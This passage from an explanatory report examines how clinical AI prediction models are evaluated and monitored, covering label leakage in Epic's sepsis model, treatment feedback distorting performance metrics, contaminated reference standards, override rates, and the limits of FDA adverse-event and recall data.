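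The number of alerts does not show how many are correct. Suppose that 12 of every 100 alerts were correct before the pandemic, and that the number of alerts then rose from 100 to 143. If 17 of the 143 were correct, precision stayed at 12%. If 12 were correct, it fell to 8%, and if 30 were correct, it rose to 21%. Precision can also change while the count stays steady, since 100 alerts a day could include 12 correct ones in one month and 6 in the next.

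Other evidence suggests that the model still ranked patients about as well as before. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model's discrimination was similar for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This doesn't establish whether its calibration changed. To settle the question, physicians would have had to review a sample of alerts from before and after the change.

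Pausing the alerts was still reasonable. Staff had less time to answer them, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so that response may not suit a patient with a virus. The pause is evidence that the alerts had become unworkable, but it does not establish that the model's performance had declined.

### When the score follows the clinician's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually acts before the patient meets the formal criteria, and may order a lactate test, take blood cultures and start antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the doctor's order for them could raise the patient's risk score. If the patient met the sepsis criteria an hour later, a standard evaluation would count the high score as a correct early prediction, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis first. Researchers call this label leakage because information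 about the outcome has leaked into the model's inputs.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians had recognised a possible infection. Clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. They then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

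| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's AUROC of 0.87, high enough to satisfy many hospitals, was calculated partly from the scores of patients who already had sepsis. When only predictions made before clinicians acted were counted, the model did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was 5%, and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospitalisations, so an alert at that stage gave a nurse almost no information about the patient's risk.

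AUROC fell the most, to 0.53, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the blood culture, and the least, to 0.61, when they counted only those made before fluids. Doctors often order a culture because they strongly suspect infection, so this pattern fits the idea that the model's predictions reflected that suspicion. This would also explain why Burgin and colleagues found, in another study, that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

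Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because earlier predictions also have less information behind them. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of clinical recognition and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so a good part of the Epic model's drop might have occurred without any leakage.

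The scoring method may have contributed too, because it used only the highest score from each hospitalisation. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while half of those without sepsis stayed for more than 86 hours and often had far longer to produce one high score by chance. That could push an uninformative model slightly below 0.5.

In this case, the doctors' good judgement hid the model's weakness. The better they were at recognising sepsis early, the more useful information their orders gave the score, and the better the model looked in a conventional evaluation. Comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first relevant order reveals the problem. This takes little extra work because hospitals already store both times, but an order is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Some doctors order lactate tests routinely, and others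 suspect sepsis for an hour before ordering anything.

### What the 2026 validations add

The original model's reputation has not recovered. TechTarget reports that the model averaged an AUROC of 0.65 across the outside studies reviewed by Patel and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, although Epic had released a second version in 2022.

The second version is clearly better. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and 0.82 to 0.92 for its successor, which did better at every site. They then repeated Kamran's test, discarding predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, while the original did not maintain its performance in the same test. The new version's correct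 alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The hospitals ran the model's second version without showing its scores to clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition used to train it), 0.94 under the definition for US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance.

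That study also found little or no loss when the researchers kept only predictions made before cultures and antibiotics. This result is almost guaranteed for two of the three definitions, however, because under Sepsis-3 the researchers dated the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so they had already discarded nearly all later predictions. The lactate test isn't used to date the start, and the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order. In the four-system study, the AUROC stayed at 0.81 or higher with the same cut-off. The second version therefore seems to add something to clinicians' own suspicion, but how much probably depends on the hospital.

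A model's measured performance also depends heavily on what researchers count as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, without local tuning. They first used the common method of counting one score per patient, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay.

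This method ignores any false alarm that a patient with sepsis set off two days before the sepsis began. When the researchers instead tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next 8 hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. These hourly figures are closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences, but a hospital board is more likely to see the figures from the first method.

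### How treatment distorts monitoring

Validation studies happen only occasionally, so hospitals also need to monitor a model in daily use. The obvious measure, how many flagged patients go on to deteriorate, is affected by the alerts themselves, because a useful alert leads to treatment.

Suppose that a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff respond to the alerts, and the extra treatment prevents half of these deteriorations, so only 20 are recorded. A year later the patients have changed, and only 30 of every 100 flagged would deteriorate without extra treatment. By then staff ignore the alerts, so all 30 deteriorate.

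| | Would deteriorate without treatment | Prevented | Recorded | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Second year | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30% |

Precision is another name for positive predictive value. The model became worse at picking out patients at risk and ten more of the flagged patients deteriorated, yet measured precision rose by half. If staff had kept responding, the record would have shown 15 deteriorations, and the decline would have been visible. The relation is:

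measured precision = true precision × (1 − share of deteriorations that treatment prevents)

A monitoring chart shows only the left-hand side, so readers cannot use it to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the response. In this example, the two changes moved the charted value in opposite directions.

A sound model can also appear to be failing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published health-record model. They kept its predictions but changed the outcomes of some flagged patients, as if extra treatment had worked.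 The measured AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and effective. A hospital that blamed the model for this fall might retrain it or switch it off even though it was helping patients.

A model's discrimination can even rise because the model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped most. Without it they die sooner, as the model predicted, and its discrimination rises.

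In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. When the hospital stops treating the first group, only 20 of those patients survive. The survival gap between the groups is wider, so the AUROC rises to 0.71, although 20 more patients have died.

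Good calibration is not a reliable sign of success either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for treatment decisions. If flagged patients had a 40% risk of deteriorating beforehand and 40% of them still deteriorate, the alerts have not improved their outcomes. These proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real cases are more complicated, but the proofs show that a stable or rising score is not evidence of benefit.

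The most direct way to expose the distortion is to withhold the alert from a random sample of patients and see how many deteriorate. In the example above, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in true precision from 40% to 30% would require withholding about 180 alerts. If staff would have responded to those alerts and prevented half of the deteriorations, withholding them would cause avoidable harm to about 30 patients. Ansari and colleagues raise this ethical objection, which becomes stronger once clinicians depend on a tool.

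Their own proposal corrects the figures by calculation instead:

true precision = measured precision − (change in the outcome rate caused by the tool ÷ share of patients flagged)

If the 100 patients flagged in the first year were among 1,000 in total, the 20 prevented deteriorations lowered the outcome rate by 0.02, and the share flagged was 0.10. The corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 40%, which matches the true precision. But it is hard to know how many deteriorations the tool prevented. Ansari and colleagues estimate this from how well the treatment works and how often clinicians gave it before and after the tool was introduced. The estimate requires records of every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and nobody can verify that the records are that complete. The method also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, so it does not yet apply to a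 sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

### Monitoring the patients whom nobody treated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor only patients who received standard care without the extra treatment. The tool has not altered those patients' outcomes, so there is no need to estimate the treatment's effect.

However, untreated patients are not typical. Most have low predicted risks, and the mix changes as clinicians' trust in the tool changes. An overall measure such as the AUROC could therefore change simply because clinicians had started treating different people. Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. For example, they check whether the share who deteriorate has changed among those with a predicted risk of 30%.

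This comparison is valid if either of two assumptions holds. One is conditional exchangeability:

risk without treatment, among untreated patients with score q = risk without treatment, among all patients with score q

The method assumes that, among patients with the same score, nothing else doctors use to choose whom to treat is related to the outcome. This is rarely true, because a doctor at the bedside can see that one of two patients with the same score looks much worse. The method can account for such differences if they are recorded, but a doctor's impression often isn't.

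The other assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows for those impressions as long as their effect stays the same:

(risk among all patients with score q) − (risk among untreated patients with score q) = the same amount at all times

Suppose that 30% of all patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the ones who look worst, so only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate, which is 10 points below the risk for the whole group. If the untreated rate later rises to 35% and the gap is still 10 points, the risk for the whole group has risen to 45%. The untreated rate is too low both times, but its 15-point rise matches the rise in the whole group's risk.

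The monitoring uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a technique from industrial quality control. In simplified form, each untreated patient adds the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not) minus the expected risk. At an expected risk of 30%, a patient who deteriorates adds 0.7 and one who does not subtracts 0.3. While the model is right, these additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If the true risk rises to 50%, each patient adds 0.2 on average, so after 100 patients the sum is about 20.

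Nobody knows when a change will begin, so the software calculates the sum from every possible starting point and keeps the largest. To set the alarm limit, it simulates many series of patients for whom nothing has changed and chooses a limit that few of these series exceed. In most of their simulations, Feng and colleagues aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The actual rate was close to 10% only when they had enough early data to establish how the model normally performed.

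The simulations also show how over-reliance can hide distribution shift. When clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, almost no high-scoring patients remained untreated. If the shift mainly affected those high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than it did with less trusting clinicians. If the shift was as large among low-risk patients as among high-risk ones, trust made little difference to when the alarm came. A hospital whose staff follow every alert may therefore discover later than other hospitals that the alerts have become wrong.

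A change in risk is even harder to detect when clinicians' behaviour changes at the same time. Suppose the risk at a given score rises from 30% to 40%, but worried doctors get better at spotting and treating the sickest patients. If the gap between that risk and the rate among untreated patients grows from 10 points to 20, the untreated rate stays at 20% and the method raises no alarm. In the worst such simulation, the method's power to detect the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely, but staff often react to a change in a tool, as the nurses at Michigan did when they complained within a month.

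The researchers applied the method to a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The alarm sounded during the pandemic when they used a fixed version of the model, while a version they retrained continually stayed well calibrated. For sepsis, the method would need an outcome other than the usual one. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who gets no antibiotics cannot count as a case, so untreated patients would seem never to develop sepsis. A hospital could monitor septic shock or death instead, but detecting a change would take longer because these are rarer. Ansari and colleagues add that the method shows whether performance has changed but not by how much.

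### When the tool shapes the diagnosis that validates it

Treatment usually makes a good model look worse, but an alert can make a bad model look better by changing who receives the diagnosis. Researchers score a model against a reference standard, which is the record of who really had the disease. The reference standard is contaminated when the model's output has influenced that record.

The Sepsis-3 definition can hide a model's false alarms because it requires a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics, both of which an alert can prompt. Suppose that a model flags 100 patients with failing organs, of whom 20 have an infection that doctors would have treated even without an alert. Because of the alerts, doctors also take cultures from 20 uninfected patients and give them repeated doses of antibiotics as a precaution. The record now shows 40 cases of sepsis among the 100, so the model's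 measured precision has doubled. The record still omits any infected patient whom nobody tested.

In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have affected their labels in this way and inflated the model's accuracy. They report, as some reassurance, that the proportion of patients with sepsis did not change significantly when the new version arrived. But the original version was already sending alerts at all four sites, so the earlier figures could have been contaminated too. Tufts and Mass General Brigham provide stronger evidence against contamination, because clinicians there did not see the new version's scores. The AUROC per patient at these hospitals was 0.86 and 0.89, within the range at the four live sites. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of the new version's good results, although the hospitals differ in other ways.

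Contamination can also make a tool seem to save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the original model's alerts began. The researchers had identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, and the alerts add 50 patients with mild cases, 1 of whom dies, mortality falls from 20% to 14% even if the alerts save no one.

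Running the model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians, would expose the problem because the scores could not influence anyone's diagnosis. Wong and colleagues could not do this because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Hospitals can keep the alerts on and instead have physicians who cannot see the scores review a random sample of records, including those of patients who set off no alert. This is slow because sepsis is rare enough that hundreds of unflagged records might contain only a few missed cases. The reviewers also cannot know what a culture would have shown if no one took it.

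### When clinicians make up for a failing model

Attentive staff can keep patients safe from a poor model, which also keeps the model's failures out of incident reports. At Michigan, the original model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, but clinicians usually ordered tests or treatment before patients met the criteria. Someone who looked only at treatment times might have concluded that the alerts were working.

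In an invented example, a model misses 40 of every 100 sepsis cases, and staff notice 90% of those, so 4 patients get treatment too late. The patient population then changes, and the model misses 60 of every 100. Because staff still notice 90% of the missed cases, late treatments rise only to 6, which a hospital could easily mistake for chance. Then a winter surge doubles the workload, staff notice only half of the missed cases, and late treatments rise to 30.

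| | Missed by the model | Noticed by staff | Treated late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, normal workload | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Worse model, normal workload | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Worse model, heavy workload | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The model had been getting worse for months, but the extra harm became visible only when the surge left staff unable to compensate. Late treatments jumped from 6 to 30 that month, so an investigator would naturally blame the workload. With the original model, the same surge would have caused 20 late treatments. The sepsis validations did not measure how well staff compensate at different workloads, so the size of this effect in real hospitals is unknown.

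To detect the decline before the surge, the hospital would need to track how often the model flags a patient before clinicians act, separately from patients' outcomes. In the example, that figure would have dropped while late treatments barely changed. The hospital has to link alerts, orders and confirmed cases every month, and it needs enough confirmed cases for the trend to be reliable. Comparing quiet shifts with busy ones would show how much the hospital relies on its staff to catch what the model misses, but busy shifts may also have sicker patients, which would account for some of the difference.

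### What a high override rate can mean

An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or not to follow it. Hospitals can easily count overrides, and a rate of 90% looks like a clear sign of a problem, but the rate does not show what the problem is.

Suppose clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts. If only 5 were correct and all 5 were among the 10 that clinicians accepted, the model is poor and the staff are filtering its output very well. If 40 were correct, clinicians must have dismissed at least 30 of them, and the main problem is how clinicians respond. Alternatively, most of the alerts may have been correct but late, and clinicians dismissed them because they were already treating the patients. The findings at Michigan make this plausible for the original Epic model.

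Ansari and colleagues note that when patients' outcomes fail to improve after a hospital introduces a tool, the model may be poor, clinicians may not trust it enough to act, or no effective treatment may exist. Outcomes alone do not show which of these is the cause, and retraining the model would help only in the first case.

Many hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting them for some hours after one fires, but this can hide a correct alert behind an earlier false one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced later, more useful alerts. For example, if an alert fires at 8 a.m. and sepsis begins at 6 p.m., the alert is too early to count as correct, and the mute lasts until 4 p.m. A noon alert would have been correct,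 but the mute suppresses it. A review of the overrides would find the dismissed false alarm but no sign of the noon alert.

Experts can tell a bad model from a bad response by judging a random sample of alerts, both accepted and overridden, using only what the clinician could have known at the time. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues included an expert review of this kind. It found most of the serious warnings sound and most of the clinicians' choices unjustified, which suggests that the response was the larger problem there. These reviews take experts many hours, and the experts may disagree about borderline cases. Asking clinicians to give a reason for each override takes less of the experts' time, but it adds work to every alert, and a nurse who gets 24 false alerts for every true one has little incentive to choose carefully from a menu of reasons.

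## What do incident reports show about causes?

An incident database holds only the events that someone noticed, connected to the tool and reported, whereas experts who review a random sample of alerts see the tool's successes as well as its failures. Much of the published evidence on medical AI comes from the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. Its reports show that certain failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often they happen and even weaker evidence of what causes them.

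### Who reports, and what a report contains

The duty to report falls mainly on manufacturers. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a manufacturer must report when it learns of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

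Hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report a malfunction that a nurse caught before it harmed a patient. Clinicians and patients can report any problem voluntarily.

These duties apply to medical devices. Some decision-support software is not a medical device, so no one has to tell the FDA when its failures harm patients.

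The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists report fields for the device's name, the date, the type of event (death, serious injury or malfunction) and codes for the problem. The reporter describes the event in words, and the manufacturer can add its own account. There is no field for the model's output, its stated confidence, or what the clinician thought before seeing the output. Reporters may include these details in the description, but many will not know them.

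### Why the reports establish neither cause nor frequency

Someone filing a report needs only a reasonable suspicion that the device contributed to the event, and filing is not an admission that it did. The FDA warns that nobody can determine the cause of an event, or how common such events are, from these reports alone. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified that the device was responsible. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, staff may not connect an event with a device, know how to report it, or work in a place where reporting is usual.

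The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of events. The FDA, which receives over two million device reports a year, explains in *MDR Data Files* that if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report one event, the database holds four records of it.

The most serious gap is that MAUDE doesn't record how many times people used a device, which is the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Ten failures would appear as ten reports whether the device was used 1,000 times (a 1% failure rate) or 100,000 times (0.01%). *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, found no single estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare that has a denominator.

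In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is to replace MAUDE and several other databases. Reports should appear sooner and be easier to search, but the new system will not supply facts that reporters left out. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the requirements for submitting reports stay the same, apart from some changes to codes.

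### Device problems and use problems

An Australian team tried to sort MAUDE reports by cause. The researchers searched for 508 devices that earlier publications had listed as using AI, then checked that the devices they found used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices, reported between January 2015 and October 2021. Patients were harmed in 43 of the events (16%). Another 175 events involved hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

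Two researchers independently put each event into a single category, based on the root cause the reporter identified or, if there was none, the factor that seemed most important. They classed 248 events (93%) as device problems and 18 (7%) as use problems. Problems getting data into the device accounted for 218 events (82%).

In 203 of the 218 events that make up the 82%, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical or electrical faults, such as a scanner arm moving unexpectedly or a scan stopping halfway. Only 15 involved data that arrived with errors, so the 82% doesn't show that shifted or faulty data is the main danger in medical AI. An incorrect or inaccurate result from the algorithm was the main cause in 25 events, about 9% of the total.

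One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events. If all 184 were data-input problems, such problems made up 34 of the 82 events involving other devices, or about 41%, compared with about 82% of all events. The overall figure therefore reflects faults in that one model more than it reflects medical AI in general.

The researchers also found that use problems were 4.2 times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The difference remains after excluding the mammography machine, which accounted for 26 of the 43 harmful events, mostly repeat X-rays.

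| Type of problem | Events | Events with harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Device, without the mammography machine | about 64 | about 7 | about 11% |

The last row counts all of the machine's events as device problems. In one event, staff misplaced biopsy markers because of incorrectly entered data. That may have been a use problem, but reclassifying it would barely change the figures.

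The reporting rules could still explain much of the difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a doctor who misreads an output without harming anyone has little reason to tell the manufacturer. Suppose 100 use problems occur and 10 cause harm. If people report all 10 harmful ones but only 8 of the 90 harmless ones, the database will show harm in 10 of 18 use problems, as it did here, even though the true share is 10%. Use problems may well be more dangerous, but these reports are not enough to show it.

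### One cause for each event

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, so the account of what went wrong usually came from a company with an interest in how the cause was assigned. In five events, a consumer heart monitor displayed a normal heart rhythm to people who were having heart attacks. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer disclosed this in the labelling. The manufacturer therefore attributed the events to use error, and the researchers also classed them as use problems.

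Someone else could reasonably have blamed the design. A person with chest pain who sees "normal" on a heart monitor is likely to feel reassured, and at least one of the five delayed going to hospital. Calling this a use error doesn't explain why several people independently made the same mistake. These users were patients, but clinicians can make the same error of omission when a tool gives no warning.

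Assigning each event a single category also hides combinations of causes. In one radiotherapy case, a person planning treatment from home on a laptop with a small screen accidentally moved the target area. No one noticed the mistake when reviewing and approving the plan, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The small screen, the accidental click and the failed review may all have been necessary for the error, but the event counts as one use problem.

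If an algorithm was wrong and a doctor followed it, the researchers would also have had to choose between classifying the case as an algorithm error and classifying it as a use problem. The split of 93% to 7% therefore cannot show how often the two occurred together, and it doesn't mean that devices were 93% responsible for the harm.

The results are also weak evidence about decision support, because most of the devices were scanners, monitors and other equipment that used machine learning. Only one event involved software that marks suspicious areas on an image, and five involved drug-dose calculators.

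### What the reports leave out

More recent reports have similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers caution that the high counts do not make these bad products, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

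The type of place where the event happened was missing from all 943 reports. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. An investigator who suspects distribution shift needs to know where and when the errors occurred. Ten wrong results at one hospital in the week after a software update would be a strong clue. Outside researchers could not find such a cluster even in complete reports, because the FDA has to remove the hospital's identity before publication.

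The recorded event type can also be misleading. Only two reports were classed as deaths, both among users of the glucose meter. In one, the patient's spouse later clarified that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the patient had many health problems and nothing indicated that the device was involved.

Babic and colleagues make the same criticism, less convincingly, of a report about HeartFlow, a product that analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries. A patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the false result to an analyst's mistake, not the software, so the researchers consider the label "injury" inaccurate. However, the rules count user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, and a report requires only that the device may have contributed. "Injury" fairly describes what happened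 to the patient, but people who count such labels may read them as statements about the cause.

Even a complete report could not reveal some failures. Babic and colleagues point out that poor calibration shows only across many patients, so a report about one patient cannot reveal it. Gradual distribution shift is hard to see for the same reason. Over-reliance is hard to identify unless the reporter knows what the clinician would have done without the tool.

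### Finding AI's role under US, EU and UK systems

In the United States, the duty to report depends on whether the device may have contributed to the harm, regardless of whether its AI did. The FDA's MAUDE database has no separate field for AI's role, so researchers have to search for each device on a list of AI devices and then read the descriptions in the reports.

*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators as they stood in May 2025 and found the same obstacle elsewhere. Most did not tag devices as AI-enabled. The standard device names used in the European Union include no terms for AI. EU countries kept their own records of adverse events because the shared database, EUDAMED, did not yet include them. The UK published safety notices separately from its register of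 devices, and the register did not disclose device names.

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, which staff compile by hand. Ong and colleagues found the list's definition unclear and doubted whether some of the devices belonged on it. An analysis that starts from this list can therefore include harm from products in which AI does very little.

### What recalls add

Recalls should be more informative, because a company that corrects or withdraws a product has to investigate what went wrong. Three recent analyses looked at overlapping groups of FDA-authorised AI devices.

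*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined adverse events and recalls for 691 devices. Only 36 of the devices accounted for all 489 adverse events, which included 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) counted the recorded root causes of 162 recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied which reported problems were associated with a recall.

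| Analysis | Devices studied | Recalls | Main finding on causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113 recalls of 40 devices | 75% of recalls involved software issues |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | 42% had software design as the root cause, 1% use error |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled | 12 of the 43 had reported usage problems |

"Software" here covers much more than a model's wrong predictions. The recalls that Lin and colleagues describe include images displayed flipped, scans that went missing and a program that could open another patient's scan for comparison. These programming faults could occur without any machine learning. At least one recall concerned a tool that detected too few cases, but the totals don't separate such failures from the rest.

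The recorded causes also come mainly from the manufacturers' investigations, though the FDA checks their reasoning. Chen and colleagues studied 162 recalls, and in 37 of them (23%) the recorded cause was that the company was still investigating.

Only two recalls were attributed to use error. This is weak evidence that clinicians rarely misuse AI, because a recall can correct a company's software but not a doctor's habit of trusting it. Use error is just as rare a cause of medical device recalls in general, accounting for 273 of 43,100.

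Ren and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems (39%), compared with 31 of the 872 others (3.6%). After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that devices with usage problems were about 3.3 times as likely to be recalled at any given time. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, was 0.97 to 10.71, so the association could be very large or absent. Reports with too little information were associated with recall about as strongly (ratio 3.1, interval 0.90 to 12.87).

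Ren and colleagues write that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but their method cannot show this. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with a device, not whether the report came before the recall or led to it. Some of their data came from European safety notices, which manufacturers issue when they are already correcting a product. A widely used device is also likely to have more reports of every kind. The researchers could record several problems for each device, but they had too few recalls to test whether particular problems did more harm in combination.

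Reuters describes a 2025 research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Recalls this early suggest flaws present at launch more than a gradual change in patients, although a newly installed device can also fail because the hospital's patients differ from those it was developed on.

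### A disputed rise in reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows how hard it is to attribute harm to AI from these reports. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, so it is not a typical decision-support tool. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software.

In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. Reports after the change describe at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. The reports are unconfirmed.

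Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in Acclarent's TruDi system contributed to their injuries. One of them argues that TruDi was arguably safer before the AI was added. Acclarent denied the allegations in both cases, which were ongoing when Reuters published its article. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

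Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. But Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used the system. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change, whereas if they used it twice as often, that number rose about 4.5 times. Even an increase in reports per operation would not prove that the AI was responsible, because other parts of the system may have changed, and surgeons or manufacturers may have become more willing to report.

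According to a post by Acclarent, the machine learning in TruDi identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved a wrong instrument location, which may come from a different part of the system. But one lawsuit alleges that the AI made the whole integrated system less reliable. To determine whether the AI contributed to the injuries, investigators would need to know which component produced the wrong location, and the public reports don't establish that.

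The surgeon's reliance on the display is another possible cause. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Reuters could not review those records. If the lawyer is right, the display may have been wrong, the surgeon may have trusted it too much, or both.

The reports do not prove causation, as Integra says, but Integra understates their significance. A manufacturer has to report an event only if information reasonably suggests that its device may have contributed to harm or malfunctioned. The increase in reports justifies investigating TruDi, but it is not a good basis for concluding that AI injured these patients.

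### Wrong outputs that nobody notices

In August 2026, the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. Clinicians and hospitals can voluntarily report errors, malfunctions and near misses, including wrong outputs that someone caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. The network covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so it can take reports about software that the FDA doesn't regulate.

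ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who submitted it what they found. These investigations could produce much better evidence about causes than a manufacturer's account of its own product. They won't show how common the failures are, because ECRI will not know how often people used each tool or how many failures they didn't report.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

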